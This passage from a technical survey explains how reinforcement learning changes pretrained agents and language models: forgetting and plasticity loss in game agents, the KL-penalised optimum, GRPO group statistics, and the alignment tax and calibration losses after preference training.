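The randomly initialized agent failed to collect even the first item, a log. Collecting one takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even when the agent is facing a tree. Baker and colleagues estimate that a naive random policy would succeed with probability $(1/2)^{60}$, or about once in $10^{18}$ attempts, so RL had practically no successes to reinforce. The pretrained agent got much further but did not learn to smelt iron. The researchers think its starting policy had too low a probability of smelting, even with the materials in hand.

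The best agent made iron pickaxes in over 80% of games and collected diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for human players with the same goal. The humans were still better at the last step, making a diamond pickaxe in 12% of games. Before RL, the pretrained policy had got no further than crafting tables in 2,500 hour-long test games, so RL produced a sequence that the policy had never come close to completing. But the policy had trained on videos of people performing later steps such as smelting. Because each item brought its own reward, RL needed only an occasional success at the next step, and a step that never succeeded in 2,500 games could still succeed occasionally in 1.3 million. The result is therefore better evidence that RL can combine and extend imitated skills than that it invented each step.

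Without the KL penalty, the agent made almost none of this progress. Baker and colleagues believe that while RL was improving log collection and plank making, the agent lost the ability to make a wooden pickaxe before it had received any reward for making one. They inferred this from where progress stopped and did not track the skill itself.

### Forgetting skills before they are needed

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, measured this kind of loss directly. Their simplest example is an agent that must walk right to fetch an apple and then left to carry it home. Its policy has only two adjustable numbers, a weight $w$ and a bias $b$:

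$$P(\text{right})=\sigma(w\,o+b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and the observation $o$ is $-c$ on the way out and $+c$ on the way back. Suppose pretraining covered only the way back and taught the agent to walk left by setting $b$ to −3, with $w$ near zero. The agent then walks left 95% of the time in both phases. If $c$ is small, RL on the way out mainly raises $b$. Once $b$ reaches +3, the agent walks right 95% of the time and can fetch the apple, but it also walks right when it should go home. If the agent had instead learned to walk left from a negative $w$, the change of sign in $o$ would have given the correct direction in both phases. The researchers found that forgetting was worse when the apple was further away, because the agent took longer to reach the phase where it needed the old skill.

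The same thing happened in larger networks. A simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt from a wall and push an object around a wall, in that order. Pretraining had taught it only the last two tasks. While it learned the first two by RL, its success at the last two collapsed, then recovered slowly. Over the whole sequence, plain fine-tuning performed almost the same as training from scratch. This suggests that the agent had lost the skills, since skills that were only suppressed should have given it a head start. After it relearned to push the object around the wall, it gave the original solution a lower probability than before, which suggests it had found a different one.

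An agent can become unable to complete a long task well before it has forgotten every part of it, because the whole task fails if any essential part fails. After 100,000 training steps, the arm's policy still gave high probabilities to some of the correct actions for the final task, but its success rate was already zero.

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then trained it on the whole game. The agent's success in Room 7 fell until about 20 million steps, when it began to reach that room again, and never returned to the pretrained level. Forgetting can also happen without a gap in pretraining, as it did in the dungeon game NetHack. The starting policy there had learned by imitating a rule-based program throughout the game and scored just over 5,000 points. Because it imitated the program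 imperfectly, it rarely got past the first level, so RL at first gave it almost no practice on later ones. Plain fine-tuning made the policy worse, and it did not recover.

The remedies keep the new policy $\pi_\theta$ close to the pretrained policy $\pi_*$. The two most successful ones add these terms to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rehearsal}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big],\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{kickstarting}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big]$$

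They differ only in where the situations $s$ come from. Rehearsal, which the paper calls behavioural cloning, takes them from a store $\mathcal B$ of pretraining data, while kickstarting takes them from the agent's current games. In NetHack, kickstarting worked best and raised the score to over 10,000, twice the previous record for a neural network. It failed completely in the other two environments, where it kept the agent close to the pretrained policy's behaviour in situations that pretraining had not covered. With rehearsal, the robot arm completed all four tasks 80% of the time.

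One branch of the NetHack dungeon contains a box-pushing puzzle that earns no immediate reward but unlocks valuable equipment. Early in training the agent didn't reach the puzzle, so kickstarting did little to preserve the agent's skill at solving it, while rehearsal kept training the agent on it. The usual KL penalty for language models has the same limitation as kickstarting, because it compares the policies only on the prompts and answers that come up during RL.

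A third remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most to the pretrained policy. It needs no old data, but it did worse than rehearsal in all three environments. Any of these methods can also hold an agent back if the pretrained policy was poor. The experiments included no networks with more than a billion parameters, so they do not show how severe the loss of skill is at the size of current language models.

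RL agents can also forget skills they learned through RL. AlphaStar's developers compared self-play alone, in which the agent trained only against its latest version, with a mixture that included past versions. The final ratings were nearly equal, at 1,519 and 1,540. But each agent's win rate against its hardest past version, averaged over training, was 46% with self-play alone and 71% with the mixture. An agent's rating can thus rise while it forgets how to beat strategies it once handled. In the full training run, the main agents played half their games against past players, with more games against those that beat them most often. They played up to another 15% against opponents they could no longer beat and agents trained to exploit their weaknesses.

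### Over-fitting to early experience

An agent can also impair its later learning by training too much on its first experiences. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme case, in which a simulated four-legged robot was learning to run. The agent used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains on stored experience, as DQN does. After the agent had collected 100 data points, the researchers updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone, then returned to normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

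Nobody would train an agent that way in practice, so a second experiment used a more ordinary setting, with nine updates per simulator step. This agent also performed badly. The researchers then gave its stored experience to a new agent with random weights, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected enough good data, but its network could not learn from them.

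Their remedy is to reset the last layers of the network to random values at regular intervals and keep the stored experience. Performance drops after each reset but usually recovers within a few thousand steps. On 26 Atari games, resetting one layer raised the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) from 0.380 to 0.478. On simulated control tasks, resetting the whole SAC network raised it from 501 to 656. The uncertainty ranges for SAC overlap, so the Atari result is more certain. Resetting did not help on some tasks, and deleting the stored experience at each reset seriously hurt performance.

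Nikishin and colleagues suggest that the agent recovers because the store preserves its knowledge of the world. But an agent trained first on human play has much of its knowledge in its weights, and a full reset would erase it. To keep the strategies of some of AlphaStar's training opponents varied, DeepMind periodically reset them, but only as far as the imitation policy. This discarded what they had learned by RL but preserved the skills they had learned from human play.

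### Loss of plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning. An agent that has lost plasticity may retain its old skills but struggle to acquire new ones. RL agents are especially prone to losing plasticity because their training data change whenever their policy changes, even if the game stays the same. Plasticity loss also occurs without RL. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) found severe loss in networks trained by ordinary supervised learning on thousands of image-classification tasks, one after another.

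*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the Atari algorithm DQN and its successor Rainbow also lost plasticity when the task kept changing. Loss of plasticity may also be part of why OpenAI Five levelled off below Rerun, the agent trained from scratch. But comparing the two agents can't isolate this effect, because Rerun also had the final game version and network design from the beginning.

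Researchers first attributed plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn, to over-fitting to early data. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), more recent work focuses on causes that can be measured inside the network. One is dead neurons. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If the input becomes negative for every example, the neuron passes back no learning signal, and training can no longer adjust the weights that feed it. Another cause is growth in the size of the weights, which reduces the effect of an update of a given size. A third is a collapse in the variety of features, in which many neurons carry nearly the same information and later layers therefore receive less information.

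One remedy replaces ReLU with CReLU, which passes on the positive and negative parts of the input separately, so that one of them stays active whenever the input isn't zero. In the experiments with DQN and Rainbow, this reduced the loss of plasticity, but the agents still overwrote old skills as they learned new ones. The cause of plasticity loss remains unsettled. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites competing explanations based on the curvature of the loss function, noise in the updates, and "spectral collapse", in which the loss function becomes almost flat in most directions.

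## How reward changes a pretrained language model's output probabilities

DeepMind kept AlphaStar close to human play with a KL penalty, and developers often train language models with the same kind of penalty. With this penalty, an exact formula gives the probability of every answer after ideal training. Real training can fall short of this ideal because the algorithm learns only from answers the model happens to sample. It can also have effects the formula leaves out, because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt.

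### The optimum with a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the best policy, define a target distribution that multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

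The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$, and substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and traces the result to earlier work on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a problem in probability.

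In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior probability by multiplying it by the strength of the evidence. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the trained policy approximates the updated distribution. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a weak penalty amounts to taking the evidence as absolute truth, while a strong penalty makes the update modest. Korbak and colleagues point out that the theory does not explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

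When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula becomes simpler. If the reference model succeeds with probability $c$, the optimal policy succeeds with probability

$$c'=\frac{c\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-c+c\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

This multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$.

| Success rate before | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
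|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| One in a million | 2.7 in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| Zero | Zero | Zero | Zero |

Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters. The reward of 10 in Tulu 3 would have the same effect with $\beta=1$ as a reward of 1 with $\beta=0.1$.

The same formula explains why Li and Liu warn against treating a sudden jump in scores as proof of a new capability. For two answers $a$ and $b$ it gives

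$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

A rare correct answer becomes more likely than a common wrong one when its advantage in reward, divided by $\beta$, exceeds the log of the ratio of the wrong answer's initial probability to its own. For an answer that starts at one in a million, this happens at about $\beta=0.072$. Its probability is 2% at $\beta=0.1$, 62% at 0.07 and 95% at 0.06, so a small decrease in $\beta$ can make a rare answer the usual one.

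The formula also multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, so a valid method that was three times as common as another stays three times as common. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this ideal update cannot lower pass@k for any k. If an experiment finds that RLVR reduced coverage, the cause must therefore be a difference between real training and the ideal update.

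The ideal update can make a model's answers more varied. Wu and colleagues first claimed that the update always reduces entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread, but later gave a counterexample. If a model gives the wrong one of two answers 90% of the time and training brings each answer to 50%, entropy rises.

### Training without the penalty

Many RLVR developers drop the penalty. Yue and colleagues did so when they compared RL algorithms, to avoid constraining what the model could learn. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model's distribution with wrong answers removed. Anyone with a checker could get the same distribution without training by sampling the reference model until an answer is correct. At a success rate of 2%, this takes 50 attempts on average, while the optimal policy needs one.

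When $\beta$ is exactly zero, every policy that always answers correctly achieves the maximum, including one that writes the same solution every time, and the objective no longer favours the reference model's mixture of methods. Korbak and colleagues call the extreme case, where all the probability falls on one output, distribution collapse. They argue that it would occur even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because any probability on a less than optimal output lowers the average reward. Losing variety matters more for stories or conversation than for a sum with one right answer.

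Which correct methods survive then depends on the course of training, which tends to favour those that were already common. In the simplest model, each answer has its own adjustable score, and the average update to that score is proportional to $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. If two correct methods receive the full reward but one has a probability of 3% and the other 1%, the first method's score rises three times as fast and its lead grows. The total probability of a correct answer still rises, so the problem doesn't become harder for the model, but the narrowing could do harm on a new problem that only the rarer method solves.

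Restoring the penalty does not necessarily protect coverage. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed similar but pass@128 was much lower than without it. At that coefficient, the optimum multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$, so the penalty places almost no limit on the final policy. It must have lowered pass@128 by changing the course of training, but we can't tell how from this one comparison.

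A policy trained without an explicit penalty for moving away from its starting point usually stays fairly close to it, because PPO limits the size of each update and developers stop after a finite number of updates. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, using an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance.

### What a group of sampled answers contributes

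The formula gives the end point of perfect optimisation, but GRPO has to learn from small groups of answers. In its usual form it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, it has an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong answer has about −0.26. If eight are correct, each correct answer has +1 and each wrong one −1. A rare success therefore has a large effect once the model samples it. A group in which all answers are correct or all are wrong has no effect.

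| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one success | Groups of 16 with a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0016% | 0.0016% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 2% | 28% | 28% |
| 10% | 81% | 81% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 15% |

The first row shows that training can fall far short of the formula. At $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises a problem's success rate from one in a million to 2.2%, but a run would need about 62,500 groups on that problem, on average, to sample its first success. Most runs would end before then, with no success to reinforce.

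DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps sampling until it has a full batch of groups that each contain both successes and failures. Yue and colleagues report that this takes about three to six times as many samples per batch as the other algorithms need. This sampling avoids updates on uninformative groups, but the model still has to produce the rare success.

GRPO also learns from the failures in a mixed group, as *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* explains. Consider any feature of an answer, such as a particular shortcut. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers succeed, and the feature occurs in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of the answers that contain it gives a total proportional to

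$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 answers succeed. A valid shortcut that occurs in three of the successes and three of the failures scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so training makes it more common. An invalid step that occurs in two successes and nine failures scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so training makes it less common. Fine-tuning only on the successful answers would reinforce both, because the invalid step appears in two of them. GRPO doesn't identify which step caused a success, but comparing successes with failures tends to remove steps that are more common in failures. The derivation leaves out the KL term and the limit on update size, so it shows only the direction of the effect.

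### The support argument and its gap

Wu and colleagues present a theorem that on-policy RL, which trains only on the current policy's own samples, can never add an answer to the base model's support, the set of correct answers to which the model gives a probability above zero. Their proof goes one update at a time. The trained policy starts as a copy of the base model. An answer with zero probability never appears in the samples, so it contributes nothing to the update, and they conclude that its probability remains zero.

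As they acknowledge, a language model's output layer gives every token a probability above zero, so the theorem in its strict form excludes nothing. They therefore offer a second version, which covers answers whose probability under the base model is below a small threshold $\tau$, such as $10^{-4}$. After one more update, the new probability of such an answer is at most

$$\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,e^{1/\beta}\big(\tau+\sqrt{2\delta}\big)$$

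where $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence from the base model allowed so far and $\gamma$ is the share of probability that comes from deliberate exploration. This bound is weak. With $\beta=0.1$, $\tau=10^{-4}$ and no exploration, it comes to more than 2 even if $\delta$ is zero, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. With a much stronger penalty, $\beta=1$, and a tiny divergence of 0.0001, it still lets an answer rise from 0.01% to almost 4%.

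More basically, the argument depends on the assumption that an answer's probability never changes if the answer is never sampled. But a neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so an update based on one answer changes the probabilities of others, including answers to other prompts. The assumption would hold if every answer had its own adjustable number.

Suppose a model carries a digit correctly half the time, and a long addition requires 20 carries in a row. It gets the whole sum right with probability $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. If RL on single-carry problems raises the accuracy of each carry to 99%, that probability rises to $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. The model has never sampled a correct answer to the long sum during training, and may never have seen that sum.

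*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* describes a real case of this kind. Of the training problems, 60% were short enough to solve with the elementary rules the model had learned in pretraining, and none came from the two hardest levels. Yet the RL-trained model learned to solve problems from those levels, where the base model had solved none.

Wu and colleagues also calculate that if a model fails all of 8,192 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula would raise that rate to 89%. Pure reweighting could therefore let the trained model usually solve a problem that the base model never solved in 8,192 attempts. RL can directly reinforce only the answers it samples, but neither version of the theorem rules out RL making common an answer that was practically unreachable for the base model.

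### Elicitation and creation as free energy

Li and Liu (2026) describe the same reweighting in terms of free energy, a quantity from physics that balances a system's energy against its disorder. Each answer has an energy equal to minus its reward, $\beta$ acts as the temperature, and the optimal policy is the distribution that minimises

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\,[E(y)]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

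Supervised fine-tuning fits the same framework if an answer's energy is $-\beta\log\big(p_{\text{demo}}(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, where $p_{\text{demo}}$ is its probability among the example answers. The ratio becomes very large when the examples contain something the base model would almost never write. Li and Liu take this as a sign that reweighting no longer describes the training, because the examples have added new information.

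One classification sorts target behaviours by how easily the base model can reach them. Some lie in "basins", where the model already produces them reliably and training only makes them more consistent. Others lie in "tails", where they appear after many attempts and RL can amplify them. Behaviours behind "barriers" require a series of unlikely intermediate steps. The remaining behaviours lie outside the model's support, and the model can't learn them from demonstrations or rewards without new information.

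Li and Liu count crossing a barrier as capability creation and doubt that reward alone can do it. They credit methods that change how a model generates its attempts: a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that supply outside information. The Minecraft agents fit this account, since a reward for each item led them through a sequence they would hardly ever have completed by chance. The addition example suggests that a pass/fail reward on easy problems can also be enough if the hard problems consist of the same steps.

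The physics adds no predictions to those of the KL-penalised optimum and, like that optimum, treats each prompt separately, ignoring the shared weights. Li and Liu present "accessible support" as a diagnostic idea with no single agreed way to measure it. Its practical use is to make researchers specify how a new behaviour became reachable.

### Information in a pass/fail reward

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, and usually less. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information is

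$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail reward carries an average of 1 bit of information per attempt at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.0015 bits at 0.01%. The average is so low at 0.01% because almost every attempt fails, and an expected failure reveals almost nothing. In supervised training, every token of the example is a target, so an example of several thousand tokens can supply thousands of bits.

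In Yue and colleagues' training settings, each batch had 128 problems with 8 answers apiece, and each answer could be up to 8,192 tokens long. The model could therefore write more than 8 million tokens per batch and receive at most 1,024 bits of reward.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues from this limit that a model gains far less information from a given amount of computing in RL than in pretraining. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues argue that because RL supplies so few bits, a small set of added weights can store what the model learns, and developers need not retrain the whole network.

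Both arguments allow for RL to change behaviour substantially. Picking out one possibility in a million takes about 20 bits, so a small amount of information can select a complete strategy that the model already contains. Those bits are hard to collect when success is rare. At a success rate of one in a million, a million attempts yield about 21 bits on average, nearly all of them from the one expected success. Supervised examples are far more efficient than a few bits of reward for teaching a large body of facts.

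The limit also applies to games. The RL stage of the original AlphaGo used only wins and losses, so its 1.28 million games supplied at most 1.28 million bits. That was enough to make its policy network much stronger than imitation alone had.

### Comparison with game agents

Yue and colleagues suggest that RL has so far done less for language models than for agents such as AlphaGo Zero mainly because language offers vastly more possible actions and because language models start from a pretrained policy. Differences in feedback, tasks and cost also matter.

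| | Game agents | Language models with RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random for AlphaGo Zero, imitated from people for AlphaStar | Base model or fine-tuned model |
| Choices at each step | 362 in Go, about $10^{26}$ in StarCraft II | On the order of 100,000 tokens |
| Feedback | A search target for every move in AlphaGo Zero, rewards for events in Dota 2 | Usually one pass/fail result per answer |
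| Source of harder tasks | An opponent that improves with the agent | A collection of problems, often fixed |
| Episodes in one run | 44 million games for AlphaZero in chess | About 460,000 answers in a run by Yue and colleagues |

Yue and colleagues argue that the pretrained policy both helps and limits reinforcement learning. It lets the model earn rewards, which it would practically never do by writing random tokens. But most samples resemble what the pretrained model would have written anyway, and those that depart far from it are usually nonsense and earn nothing, so training reinforces familiar answers. This explanation is plausible, but Yue and colleagues do not test it separately from the other differences.

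AlphaStar had far more choices at each step than a language model and also started from human data, yet RL improved it greatly. This is a reason to doubt that a large action space and a starting policy trained on human data are enough to limit what RL can learn. However, AlphaStar's opponents kept improving throughout training.

Feedback may be a more important difference. AlphaGo Zero's search corrected individual moves, whereas GRPO scores only whole answers, so separating one wrong step from 50 correct ones requires comparing many answers. Yue and colleagues note that the RLVR methods they studied gave the model a single turn, with no chance to revise its answer after feedback. They propose training over several turns in an environment that responds to the model's actions.

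More episodes can make up for sparse feedback, but the computation each episode takes limits how many can be run. AlphaZero used a lot of computation per game because it searched before every move, but the search also improved its training targets. A language model with billions of weights has to generate thousands of tokens one after another, and it gets one result at the end. Yue and colleagues' run was an academic experiment, and a large company can generate many more answers.

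More answers help only while the problems remain suitably difficult. Self-play ensures this automatically, but a fixed collection of problems does not. As the model improves, more of its groups of answers contain only successes, and these contribute nothing to training, just like the problems it never solves. Developers then have to write or generate new problems that the model solves only sometimes.

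## What language models lose after training on human preferences

Because a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, training it on customers' requests can change how well it translates French. Researchers have measured three kinds of loss after preference training. Benchmark accuracy can fall, which they call the alignment tax. Calibration can worsen, so that the model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right. The model's output can also become less varied. These losses can occur separately. For example, GPT-4's exam scores hardly changed after preference training, but its calibration became clearly worse.

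Preference training usually consists of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, so comparing the base model with the final model can't show which stage caused a loss.

### InstructGPT's losses and their repair

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 before preference training, after SFT, and after RL with PPO. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter model. The prompts had no worked examples, except those for TruthfulQA, which had six. F1 and BLEU measure how much the wording of an output overlaps with that of a reference answer.

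| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, reading comprehension (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reading with some arithmetic (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 78.1% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 80.7% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |

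Most of the fall on DROP came with SFT, while most of the fall on SQuAD and translation came with RL. Nearly all of the gain on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, also came with RL. This division is approximate because OpenAI started RL from models fine-tuned for two epochs with 10% pretraining data mixed in, which may differ from the SFT models it tested.

OpenAI recovered much of the loss by continuing ordinary pretraining during RL. The objective gains a third term:

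$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}[\log\pi(z)]$$

The new term rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text $z$ well, and $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. A weight of 27.8 worked for all three model sizes, and the contractors liked the outputs as much as before. The extra text doubled the training time. Even so, training the largest model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

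Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. When OpenAI raised the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times its default, for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the losses on SQuAD and DROP remained and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty, like kickstarting in game agents, does little to protect skills that RL rarely exercises, and questions about a supplied text made up only 2.6% of customers' prompts. Pretraining text works more like the rehearsal that preserved the robot arm's skills, but it doesn't protect them completely. When OpenAI doubled the length of training for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, its scores on both tests started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

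### Whether larger models lose less

Anthropic reached a more favourable result at about the same time in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It trained models of several sizes with RL and no supervised fine-tuning stage, so supervised fine-tuning cannot explain the changes it measured. Average accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion fell in the small models. In the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, it rose when the prompt contained no examples and stayed the same when it did. Anthropic had collected the human feedback using its 52-billion-parameter models, which may have favoured the larger models.

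InstructGPT shows the opposite pattern. The table gives the change in score from the SFT model to the PPO model. As before, the prompts contain no examples and the RL stage uses no pretraining text.

| Test | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | +8.5 | +0.9 | −14.0 |
| DROP | +1.4 | −0.9 | −2.7 |
| Translation | −5.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |

The type of test may explain part of the disagreement. In most of Anthropic's tests, the model chooses among given options, while in SQuAD, DROP and translation it has to write the answer. Anthropic's large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which also requires a written answer. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) likewise shows no loss on multiple-choice exam questions, with an average score of 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Neither set of results is much evidence about tasks with longer answers.

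Bai and colleagues' programming test is an exception. They took models fine-tuned on Python code and gave them the usual preference training, which contained almost no code. The larger models then solved more of the HumanEval programming problems. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they measured pass@k at seven values of k from 1 to 100, choosing the best of ten sampling settings for each model and each k. The RL-trained model did better at every k, so preference training did not reduce coverage here. But putting a couple of code examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better than RL, which suggests RL had mainly elicited an existing skill.

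### The tax in later models

Lin, Lin and colleagues (*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, 2023) separated the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning by using the fine-tuned model as their baseline. Their main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B and a simpler method than PPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains to imitate it. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse, while accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

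The best remedy they found was to average the weights from before and after preference training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Lowering $\alpha$ reduces reward somewhat but restores some of the old abilities. At a given reward, averaging preserved more ability than nearly every alternative, including stopping early and penalising changes to the weights. On two of three benchmarks, it also beat replaying pretraining data, even with four times as much replayed data as preference data. The replayed data was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. Comparisons using PPO led to similar conclusions.

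Most recent measurements use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which aims for the same KL-penalised optimum as RLHF without a separate reward model. For each prompt it takes a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ from a fixed collection and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. The model doesn't generate new answers during training, so results for DPO may not carry over to RL that does.

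In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two instruction-tuned models on 10,000 safety examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, and IFEval measures whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

| Training | Llama 8B: StrongReject | Llama 8B: IFEval | Qwen 7B: StrongReject | Qwen 7B: IFEval |
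|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 | 44.8 | 64.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.9 | 43.3 | 95.5 | 51.9 |
| With weight averaging | 83.3 | 62.1 | 73.4 | 60.4 |
| With general data mixed in | 75.7 | 59.2 | 73.2 | 56.9 |
| With gradient projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 97.1 | 64.0 |

The models lost much more instruction-following ability than knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, Llama fell only from 71.1 to 69.0 and Qwen from 73.5 to 72.1. DPO alone reduced Llama's instruction-following score on IFEval to 41.2, while SFT alone reduced it to 57.1. SFT hurt Qwen more, leaving it at 57.3, compared with 63.2 after DPO.

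Gradient projection, the remedy that Sun and colleagues propose, removes the part of each safety update that would interfere with selected abilities. They first measure the directions in which small weight changes would most affect the model's loss on a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions and $g$ is the safety gradient, the update uses

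$$\tilde g=g-UU^{\top}g$$

A small step along $\tilde g$ leaves the loss on those examples almost unchanged. Larger steps can change it, so the method recomputes the directions every few updates. The method protects only what the examples represent. In a test with DPO on Qwen, using only helpfulness examples did little for factual accuracy, while truthfulness examples restored most of it. Sun and colleagues ran their own comparison of the remedies. Nobody has yet shown that projection works as well with larger models or with RL.

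The size of the loss also depends on the training data. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, used DPO to train the same two models on Anthropic's harmlessness data. Llama's average over tests of knowledge, instruction-following, reasoning, code and mathematics fell by 5.42 points, and Qwen's by 1.49. Training on a selected 5% of the data cut these losses to 0.93 and 0.13. For Llama, however, a random 5% cut the loss to 1.08, so most of the reduction came from training on less data. Selection made more difference to the intended behaviour. The share of test pairs in which Llama gave the preferred answer the higher probability rose by 10.8 points with the selected data, 7.0 with the random sample and 8.7 with the full data.

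In a further test, Kim and colleagues held the amount of data constant by splitting the preference data into fifths according to how strongly Llama already favoured one answer in each pair. Training on the fifth with the weakest existing preferences lowered general ability by 0.08 points, compared with 3.48 for the fifth with the strongest. Training teaches the model little when it already favours the annotators' choice, but reversing a strong preference for the other answer takes a large change in the weights. None of these experiments used a model trained to write long chains of reasoning, so they do not show how much general ability such models lose in safety training.

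### Calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. A common summary, the expected calibration error, sorts $N$ answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, that group has a gap of 20 points.

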